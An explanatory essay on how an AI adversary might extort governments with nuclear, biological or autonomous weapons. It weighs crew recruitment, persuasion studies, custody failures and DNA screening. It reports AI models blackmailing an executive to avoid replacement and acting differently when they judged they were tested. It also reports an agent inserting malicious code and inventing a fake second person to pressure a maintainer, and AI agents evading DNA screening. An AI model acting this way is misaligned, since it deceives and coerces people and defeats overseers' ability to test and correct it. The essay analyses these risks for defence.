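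Bad conditions at one base can make crew members' chances of being turned correlated, even when an adversary approaches each officer separately. Suppose the chance of turning an officer is 0.1 per cent at nine bases out of ten and 9.1 per cent at the tenth, for an average of 1 per cent. The chance of turning both members of a randomly chosen crew is then about 0.08 per cent, eight times the 0.01 per cent it would be if every base were average. At the worst base it is about 0.8 per cent. An AI that could read complaints, court records and social media posts from every base would probably start with the worst one.

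### Persuasion

The best evidence on whether an AI can persuade people comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

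To make it hard for the AI to win, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

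In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results probably say little about how often an AI could persuade a missile officer to help an extortionist. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and risked almost nothing by agreeing with an argument or giving away a few pence, whereas the officer would risk prison and possibly a great many deaths. The gap between the AI and the human persuaders was also smaller among participants who already knew a lot about a topic (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and nuclear staff know their own procedures very well. No published study appears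 to have tested AI persuasion on people who guard, maintain or launch nuclear weapons.

The experiments are more useful for showing what gives the AI its advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human length and speed, it no longer persuaded people more than the coached debaters did. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing when their partner was making things up.

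An emergency order to a launch crew is reportedly about 150 characters long (Knight-Boyle), and the crew isn't expecting a conversation. That leaves no room for the many claims that made the AI persuasive in the experiments. An AI would do better to approach staff when they were off duty and online. The effect would then have to last until their next shift, or the AI would have to keep the conversation going. In the experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, so a single chat long before the event would probably achieve little.

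### Blackmail

An extortionist needs something to threaten people with and must be willing to use it. In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic tested whether 16 AI models from several developers would be willing. Each model managed email for an invented company and had a goal, such as promoting American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

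Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. GPT-4o did so in 15 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers changed the prompt slightly. None of the models blackmailed anyone when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict over goals. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

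The researchers designed the scenario to close off the model's other options, for example by implying that honest appeals to the executive had already failed. The rates therefore measure how often the models chose blackmail when it was almost the only way to succeed, not how often they would choose it in ordinary work. The experiments show that a model may send a threat, but because the executive was fictional, they don't show whether a real person would give in.

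All 16 models are now old, and Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this scenario. But the scenario has become famous, and a model may have learned to recognise it. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. A low rate in a well-known test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave outside a test. Events in July 2026 gave some indication of that behaviour.

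### Inventing the second person

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a hacking exercise, with internet access and some of their developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program. It researched the program's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code.

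Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that the agent replied from its first account that the code was harmless. It then made a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with the first. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked the code again with the help of Claude, an AI model from the same developer as the agent, and stood by his warning. The program's maintainer rejected the change.

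The agent had worked out that two people who agree are more convincing than one, so it supplied both. The two-person rule also relies on this. Where people give approval by message, an adversary who can invent colleagues can satisfy a rule that asks for two names, or surround the one real person with others who all seem sure. The agent's deception failed because Demir went back to the code, which didn't depend on what anyone said about it.

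AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and it isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive anyone. The attempt failed, but AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Criminals have already used the same trick successfully on a video call. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. He suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million, or roughly US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

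The employee was right to be suspicious, but he dropped his suspicion because several people he thought he knew seemed to be on the video call. People ran that fraud, using AI as a tool, and the employee had the authority to make payments. A launch crew has no comparable power to act on a video call, however convincing. Maintenance and supply staff are more exposed because they deal with outside companies and distant supervisors, often by phone or email.

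### What an AI can't bring into the room

The two-person rule works best when both people are in the same place as the weapon. A technician in a no-lone zone can see her partner, knows him from previous shifts, and can watch what he does, so an AI can't impersonate him there. The Air Force also keeps personal phones out of launch centres, so the AI can't argue with a crew during a shift or tell one officer that the other has already agreed. It has to arrange everything beforehand and rely on both people to follow through hours later, while each sits a few metres from someone who might change their mind. Even if both did so, a launch crew in peacetime would still lack the unlocking code.

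The duty to report suspicious approaches may be an AI's greatest obstacle, because it would have to approach many people to find the few who would help. If one person in a hundred would help, the AI would have to approach about a hundred to find one, on average, and the other 99 would refuse. Even if only one in 20 of those who refused reported the approach, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.6 per cent. Once a report reached the right office, commanders could warn everyone else, replace crews and change codes.

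Dozens of officers at Malmstrom kept quiet about cheating that they all knew was wrong, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on people reporting approaches. An offer from a stranger should be easier to report than a friend's cheating, but someone might stay silent if the AI was threatening to reveal their secret. People also can't report an approach they don't recognise. For example, a technician who thinks she has answered a supplier's routine question has no reason to tell anyone.

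## Whether physical custody holds against an adversary that hires people

An AI that had recruited a technician would still need someone to take the warhead, or the material for one, out of the building and past the guards. Custody is fairly strong against an adversary that can't carry anything itself, because the people it relies on might keep what they take or turn it in. Custody protects warheads better than loose uranium and plutonium. Staff can count warheads, but they have to measure uranium powder, and a small theft can go unnoticed within the measurement error.

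### From the fence to the ledger

The outermost layer of custody consists of fences, sensors and guards. A fence only has to delay thieves for longer than the guards need to reach them, but the guards can't set off until somebody notices the break-in. If the remaining barriers take ten minutes to get through and guards arrive five minutes after an alarm, the guards get there first, but if everyone ignores the alarm for twenty minutes, the thieves get through before the guards set off.

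During the Cold War, American bases in Europe kept nuclear bombs in guarded bunkers, and moving them to aircraft took hours and a large team. To be ready sooner, crews left bombs mounted on aircraft, which were not designed for secure storage. NATO addressed this with the Weapons Storage and Security System, a set of vaults in the floors of hardened aircraft shelters, which was in wide use by 1995. Each vault holds up to four bombs under a reinforced lid and is monitored by cameras and motion detectors. The programme produced 215 vaults for the US Air Force in Europe, at 13 sites in seven countries. A few armourers can load a bomb in minutes, so the bombs spend less time in the open. Because fewer people handle them, an AI has fewer people to recruit, but there are also fewer witnesses.

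A seal on a container breaks or visibly changes if someone opens it, so an inspector can tell that the contents are undisturbed without unpacking them. The seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the container. Material accounting, the last layer, combines records of what should be in each place with regular checks that it is there. Accounting can't prevent a theft either, and may reveal one only months later.

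### Counting warheads, measuring uranium

Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) reports an estimate by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Outsiders have to estimate the total, but each owner can list its own warheads individually, and a stolen one would be missing from its place.

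Bulk material comes as powder, liquid and scrap, and some of it always goes astray inside the plant. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, explains that it builds up in pipes, ducts and other equipment, so nobody expects the books to balance exactly. The amount unaccounted for over a period is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant measures its stock of 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a uranium bomb possible, with a standard error of 0.5 per cent, or 5 kilograms. If managers want a false alarm no more than one time in twenty, they can investigate only when more than about 8 kilograms seem to be missing. A thief who took that much would escape notice about half the time. The plant would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing only if the thief took about 16 kilograms.

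Whether 16 kilograms is a lot depends on how much a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, that the figures are far too high and should be about one-eighth as large, or 1 kilogram of plutonium and about 3 kilograms of uranium-235. The 16-kilogram theft in the example, which the plant would probably notice, is below the IAEA's figure for uranium but about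 five times the critics' figure.

### What the AI would have to hire

Hired thieves would have to carry a bomb, which can weigh over 300 kilograms, to a vehicle and drive it away. Some lorries now drive themselves and computers run many machine tools, but people still have to load both. Building a home-made bomb would also require people with rare skills, such as machining plutonium.

An AI could do much of the rest itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading AI systems in May 2026 could help users plan multi-step operations and generate realistic synthetic media, though their performance was uneven. An AI could hire people with stolen money, as Shulman suggested, and could also impersonate the officials whose instructions guards follow. If it got into a site's computers, it might also interfere with cameras, access lists and inventory records. No public case shows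 an AI hiring people to steal nuclear material, so these are inferences from what AI systems have done elsewhere.

One human case comes close to showing what an adversary with only an internet connection might get. *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (Roecker, 2025) describes Ethan Melzer, an American soldier and member of the Order of Nine Angles, a violent extremist group. In May 2020 his unit was about to move to a base in Turkey that a military news site later identified as Incirlik, which houses US nuclear weapons. Melzer posted classified details of the base's guard force to the group's channel on Telegram, a messaging service, hoping to bring about an attack. He is now serving 45 years in prison. The channel's readers didn't need to be near the base, and one of them could have been an AI. But Melzer had joined the army to serve the group's cause and wasn't doing it for money. The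 plot also failed, and an adversary would need far more than information about guards to get a bomb.

Hired thieves also create a problem for the AI that ideological ones might not. Once they have the weapon, they could demand more money, sell it to someone else or return it in exchange for a reward and immunity. The AI could watch them through a camera and threaten their families, but it couldn't take the weapon from them. A government could bid against the AI by publicly offering a large reward, since the thieves have already shown they will work for money.

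### Moving material and altering records

Changing an inventory record doesn't move a gram of uranium. An AI could do the first by itself, if it reached the right computer, but it would need people for the second. The two breaches can occur separately or together:

| | Honest records | Altered records |
|---|---|---|
| Material in place | No breach | Officials see a theft that never happened |
| Material gone | A count or measurement exposes the theft | The theft stays hidden until someone checks the material itself |

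An altered record is most useful to an extortionist who is bluffing. If the records show one warhead too few, a government has to take a claim of theft seriously, at least until people settle the matter by checking the warheads in person. Bulk material is harder to check because a new measurement has its own error, so officials might never fully settle a dispute over a few kilograms.

Records can also be wrong without an intruder changing them. At Minot in 2007, the schedule showed dummy warheads on missiles that carried real ones. Errors in access lists are more dangerous, because a false entry could let a recruit through a door. A false entry is less likely to work if the guard knows the staff by sight or has a copy of the list that no computer can change.

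According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA's recommendations didn't cover cyberattacks on the digital systems used for guarding and accounting until 2011. Some operators have fallen well short. Nuclear Engineering International's *Playing catch-up on cyber safety* reports that Sellafield, the main British site for handling spent nuclear fuel, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to criminal charges over gaps in its cybersecurity between 2019 and 2023, after inspectors had repeatedly raised concerns. The charges didn't allege that anyone had taken material. The IAEA is now revising its recommendations for the first time in more than a decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strengthening IAEA Nuclear Security Guidance at a Pivotal Moment* recommends that the new version do more about insiders and computer security.

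### Luch, 1992

Leonid Smirnov had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, where he weighed and accounted for highly enriched uranium. When the Soviet Union collapsed, inflation wiped out his wages, and he decided to steal some to pay for a new stove and refrigerator. Over about five months in 1992 he took roughly 1.5 kilograms of uranium, which Potter and Sokova (2002) describe as 90 per cent uranium-235. That is about 5 per cent of the IAEA's significant quantity, but over 40 per cent of the amount that critics of that threshold would use instead.

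Luch never noticed the theft. Camp writes that the institute accepted losses of up to 3 per cent of its material, and Smirnov took about 1 per cent. Since he stole 1.5 kilograms, the stock was around 150 kilograms, and a loss of 4.5 kilograms could have fallen within the limit. The institute let him work alone with the uranium, and his colleagues never questioned it. Frontline's interview with him, *Yuri Smirnov*, adds that the doors had no detectors. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police found the uranium in October only because they suspected him of stealing equipment.

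Smirnov, an insider, committed the theft, but the accounting rules and the lack of detectors let him succeed. An AI would have helped him mainly by providing a buyer. He didn't have one, and was still trying to find out whether a market existed. An AI could also have searched for people in his position at many plants and combined what they stole. If each stole as much as he did, it would have needed 19 thieves to reach the IAEA's figure, but only three to reach the critics'. A single theft of this size wouldn't be enough for a bomb, but it could give an extortionist a convincing sample to show a government.

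Smirnov was typical in being an insider. Insiders committed six of the seven known thefts or attempted thefts of weapons-usable material in the former Soviet Union between 1992 and 1998. The last was an attempt to take 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### Pelindaba, 2007

On November 8, 2007, two groups of armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African nuclear research centre whose vault held roughly 220 kilograms of uranium ready for use in a bomb. One group reached the emergency control centre and shot a firefighter, who fought back while a colleague called for help. Both groups then fled. The Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba* reports that security forces never confronted the attackers and that, more than seven years later, nobody had been charged.

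The raiders' motive is still disputed. The South African government called it a burglary. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* reports that visiting IAEA experts found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under threat at any time. But an investigator hired by the head of the state company that runs Pelindaba concluded that the raiders had inside help and special training, and were probably after the uranium. His report is unpublished, and the Center relied on people who knew its contents. Matthew Bunn, a former White House adviser on nuclear security, also rejected the burglary explanation, telling the Center that nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt security fence to steal a cellphone.

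The IAEA's finding shows that the raiders didn't get near the vault, so the raid didn't test it. The finding doesn't establish where they were heading. The claim that they had inside knowledge is better supported than the claim about their target, because the state company itself said they knew about the security measures beforehand. The fence and alarms failed because the raiders knew how to get past them, the guards failed to respond, and an insider probably helped.

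An AI could have supplied some of that inside knowledge by breaking into the site's computers, and could have kept the two groups in contact. The raid might still have failed, because a plan based on the staff schedule would have been wrong about who was there that night. The scheduled supervisor, who used a wheelchair, had swapped shifts with a colleague, and she brought her dog and her fiancé, the off-duty firefighter.

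### Y-12, 2012

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores most of America's highly enriched uranium and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. On July 28 of that year, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the outside wall of the storage building. *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that they stayed there singing and chanting until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later. They never got inside, and there was no risk that they would take any uranium.

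The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that both equipment and guards failed. A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Another camera showed the intruders, but the officer operating it didn't notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance. False alarms were so common that staff had grown used to them.

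The activists had no inside help and did not need an AI. An AI could have told a more dangerous group which equipment was faulty, since managers received a daily report on it. But it could not have got them through the wall, or off the site once a supervisor had ordered a lockdown and armoured patrols had come out.

Y-12's records were also misleading, though no one had hacked them. Official reports had rated the site's security highly since at least 2010, largely because they relied on the contractors' assessments of their own work. Managers who got the daily fault reports never worked out how the faults together affected the site's defences. An AI that wanted to hide a weakness there would not have needed to alter the records.

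### Where custody is weakest

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's index is the broadest comparison between countries. Its latest edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), gives a score from 0 to 100 (safest) to each of the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. One category reflects how much material a country has and at how many sites, and another reflects its security and control measures.

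| Country | Quantities and sites | Security and control measures |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 14 | 96 |
| United States | 25 | 89 |
| Russia | 19 | 70 |
| Pakistan | 19 | 57 |
| India | 14 | 44 |
| South Africa | 75 | 36 |
| North Korea | 28 | 27 |

India and North Korea score poorly in both columns, which makes them more worrying than countries that are weak in only one. The scores come from public information, so they measure rules and policies better than whether guards respond to alarms. On the index, the United States scored 83 for security measures in 2012, the year of the Y-12 break-in. A secretive state might also guard its material better than its score suggests.

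The trend in nuclear security is discouraging if the adversary hires people. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of the 22 countries fell by 2.5 points, the first fall since the index began. Countries with nuclear material or facilities made no progress on preventing insider threats, and eight countries enlarged their stocks. Roecker wrote in August 2025 that attention to nuclear security was at its lowest in decades. Most of the joint pledges from the nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016 are dormant, according to NTI (2025), but new countries have continued to join the one on insider threats.

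War adds to the uncertainty about where nuclear material is. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) describes the fate of Iran's highly enriched material as uncertain and reports drone strikes on nuclear facilities in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. If nobody knows where material is, an extortionist can claim to have it without stealing it or altering any records.

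Material is also more exposed in transit. Nuclear Engineering International reports that countries have told the IAEA of 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993. Nearly 55 per cent happened during transport, rising to close to 70 per cent over the past decade. These figures cover all radioactive material, including industrial sources that cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and some thieves may only have wanted the vehicle. They are weak evidence about warhead convoys, which travel under armed guard.

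No international body can force a country to fix any of this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that each state is responsible for protecting its material from theft, and that the IAEA helps only when asked. The IAEA also does not track military material, whose owners keep their accounting methods at least partly secret.

### Fewer sites or better guards

Suppose the world had 20 sites with bomb material, and an AI's hired thieves had a 0.1 per cent chance of success at 19 of them and a 2 per cent chance at the other. If they tried every site, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3.8 per cent. Halving the risk at all 19 well-guarded sites would lower that only to 2.9 per cent. Raising the weak site to the standard of the others would lower it to 2.0 per cent, and emptying the weak site would lower it to 1.9 per cent.

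On these invented numbers, removing the material is barely better than guarding it well, and dealing with the weakest site matters most because an AI would probably try it first. The advantage of removal is that it lasts. An empty vault needs no guards, while protecting a full one gets harder as cameras break, budgets shrink and guards get used to false alarms, as they did at Y-12.

Removal has to be nearly complete. The Center for Public Integrity estimated that Pelindaba held more than six times the uranium needed for a blast larger than Hiroshima's, so taking away half would still have left enough for three bombs. The Center also reported that South Africa and Washington have been at odds for years over how well the vault is guarded. Moving material to a safer country exposes it to theft on the way, but a single well-guarded journey is probably safer than decades in a poorly guarded building.

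Governments have made the most progress with civilian highly enriched uranium. According to the index, stocks were gradually falling, and research reactors can often switch to low-enriched fuel. Civilian plutonium stocks are growing because some countries keep separating it from spent fuel. Ending that separation would limit the stockpile and shut down some of the plants where workers handle plutonium in bulk, which is where a small theft is hardest to detect.

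None of this applies to warheads that a country intends to keep. Storing them at fewer bases would leave an AI fewer guard forces to recruit from, but the country would still have to guard every remaining base.

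## Weapons that have no lock and no vault

The guards and codes around nuclear weapons give an AI extortionist a reason to consider other weapons. Nobody can fit a code lock to a virus or a nerve agent, and an AI that broke into software-run weapons might not need human helpers to use them. Whether it would prefer these weapons depends on how easily it could get them and how well they work as a threat. For an AI that has knowledge but can't do physical work itself, biological weapons are probably easier to get than nuclear ones, but they are worse for bargaining.

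### Four kinds of weapon

| Weapon | Scarce material? | One place to guard? | Built-in lock? | How much of the work is knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Yes: vaults and bases | Yes | Some, but material is the main obstacle |
| Chemical | Partly: some ingredients are under control, many have industrial uses | Stockpiles, but not every factory | Only on the munition | Some, but production and delivery take equipment |
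| Biological | Little: a small sample can multiply | Known collections only | No | Most of it, plus laboratory skill |
| Armed autonomous systems | Little: many parts are commercial | Bases and depots, until the machines leave | Yes, but an AI may be able to reach it | Nearly all, once someone has built the machines |

The entries are rough judgements, since each row covers a wide range of weapons. The rows differ most in the first column. An AI that knew everything about bomb design would still have to get plutonium or uranium from whoever owned it. Chemical weapons need nothing that rare, but threatening a city takes a large quantity, and people have to produce, store and spread it. Finished chemical weapons have also become harder to steal. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared.

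Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and willing workers but not enough expertise. The sarin it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 was impure, and just over a dozen people died. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, partly because the anthrax it grew was a harmless strain. An AI could supply some of the expertise the cult lacked. It would have much more trouble finding people like the cult's members, who were ready to work on weapons for years and release them in person.

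### When the material is information

Unlike uranium, a microbe multiplies, so a thief can take too little for anyone to miss and grow more. Scientists can also make some viruses from a genetic sequence alone, whereas no description can replace uranium. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have international permission to hold smallpox, but its genetic sequence is already public, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out. In 2005 American scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which no laboratory had kept, after working out its sequence from victims' preserved tissue. An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a sequence, because copying removes nothing.

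Guarding existing microbe collections still closes off one route to a biological weapon. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them, though he died before any trial. But far more places hold dangerous microbes than hold bomb material, and governments watch them less closely. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the Defense Department for years shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries. Officials have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident, and border agents who seize suspicious biological material have no standard way to identify it.

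Since guards can't cover all of this, governments and companies have added checks where information turns into material.

### Screening DNA orders

Researchers often order custom-made DNA from a company. A company that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. An AI can design or copy a sequence without help, but it has to deal with a supplier to order the DNA.

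For most of the industry's history, American DNA synthesis companies screened orders only if they chose to. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy known as NSTM-6, which replaced a weaker framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation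 can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only private customers has no legal duty under it to screen anyone. A later president can also change it, because it is executive policy. A US Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules on DNA synthesis security. As of mid-November, neither it nor a similar House bill had become law. The heads of the largest AI companies support a legal requirement, and several of them backed an open letter in June calling for one.

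Biosecurity experts gave the new policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in Science, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States, and that ordering synthetic DNA isn't the only way to produce a dangerous pathogen.

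Her first point matters a great deal against an AI because it could place an order in any country. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent and calls for screening to be on the agenda of talks between the two governments. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers both buyers and sellers, but it is only guidance. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the European Union and New Zealand, and expects American rules to spread without a treaty if foreign companies have to screen to sell to American customers.

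Imperfect screening can still be useful, provided that refusals have consequences. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent screen, and each of them catches nine dangerous orders in ten. A dangerous order sent to a random provider would be refused 72 per cent of the time. If nobody reported refusals, a buyer who tried three times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one order through. If the first refusal led investigators to the buyer, the chance would be 28 per cent. An AI with many false identities would weaken this protection, so checking customers matters as much as checking sequences.

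### Locks on tools and limits on models

The closest thing biology has to a permissive action link is a lock on benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory so that their owners don't have to order it from a company. Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The lock is on a tool that makes material, whereas a nuclear lock is inside the weapon. It also depends on software, which an AI could attack in ways that wouldn't work on a sealed mechanical device. Gronvall notes that the rule covers only new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins for older ones but doesn't require them to.

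Governments can also control the laboratories. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes a separate American policy on federally funded work with dangerous pathogens. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear its vague wording will make the rules less clear. Like the screening policy, it relies on research funding for leverage, so it would have little effect on a private laboratory working for an AI.

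AI companies add a third kind of control by training models to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters that block dangerous answers. These limits are designed to stop people from misusing an AI. They do much less when the AI is the adversary, because the model already has whatever it learned in training, and a copy on other computers could run without the filters. Developers could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, which would limit what the model learns. A very capable model might still find or work out some of what was missing.

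### How much AI helps in the laboratory

The best evidence that laboratory work remains a serious obstacle comes from a randomised trial in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models, with safety filters off.

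Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so the difference means almost nothing. Active Site, which ran the trial, warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

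The trial's more detailed measurements somewhat favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. They had expected far more people to succeed when they planned the trial. With so few successes, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

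AI's test scores suggested a much larger effect. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by one of the trial's senior researchers, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, though the tasks were done entirely at a computer. The review also reports that AI agents beat the typical expert on tests of laboratory automation and of evading DNA screening. The result on evading screening is a reason to doubt that today's screening software will stay effective for long without regular testing.

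How long the obstacle will last depends partly on why the novices did so badly. If they mainly lacked hands-on practice, which they couldn't get from reading, a smarter model would help only a little. But an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave the participants wrong advice, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The participants' ratings support the first explanation, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

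Developers' own assessments have become more worrying since then. Anthropic distinguishes between CB-1, the ability to help substantially with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, the system card that also covers Mythos 5, reaches the same conclusion about CB-2 but calls it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says the CB-2 threshold is about whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised experts. Anthropic relied heavily on labour-intensive tests in deciding that Mythos 5.1 couldn't fill that role.

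These assessments don't contradict the trial, because they measure something different. A model can greatly help trained scientists but be of little use to a beginner who can't tell when it is wrong. Neither side has a recent laboratory result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that compared Reflection's model with Kimi K3, an openly downloadable Chinese one. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. This trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

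An AI extortionist would direct the work itself, so unlike the AI in these trials, it wouldn't depend on a novice to ask the right question. It could also look for trained people. The review suggests that users with some university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices do, but a trained biologist is also more likely to recognise dangerous work and report it. Hong and colleagues also gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an AI's recruits would have to find for themselves.

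### Weapons that run on software

An AI might be able to use an armed drone or robot without recruiting anyone. A nuclear lock works because the adversary is outside it and has to supply a code. If software aims and fires the weapon, the adversary may control the program that checks the code. Even if two officers approve every order and keep perfect records, the weapon will still carry out whatever commands its software issues.

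In Patel's interview, Shulman describes a possible result in which a government gives an order to its largely automated military, the machines don't obey, and no human force is strong enough to make them. He thinks governments might build such a military because they distrust their rivals. A country one or two years ahead could risk holding back, but in a close race, each side might fear being helpless against the other's machines. Once there were enough robot-run factories, they could produce the weapons within months.

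An AI in control of a whole army would hardly need to bargain. Extortion makes more sense after a partial break-in, when the AI controls some of the machines and their owners could still recover or destroy them. The owners would then have to rely on limits the software can't override, such as the machines' need for fuel or electricity, ammunition and repairs. If people control the only chargers for a fleet of drones that can fly for 40 minutes, the drones become useless after 40 minutes of flying. A warship with enough fuel for 40 days could remain a threat for that long.

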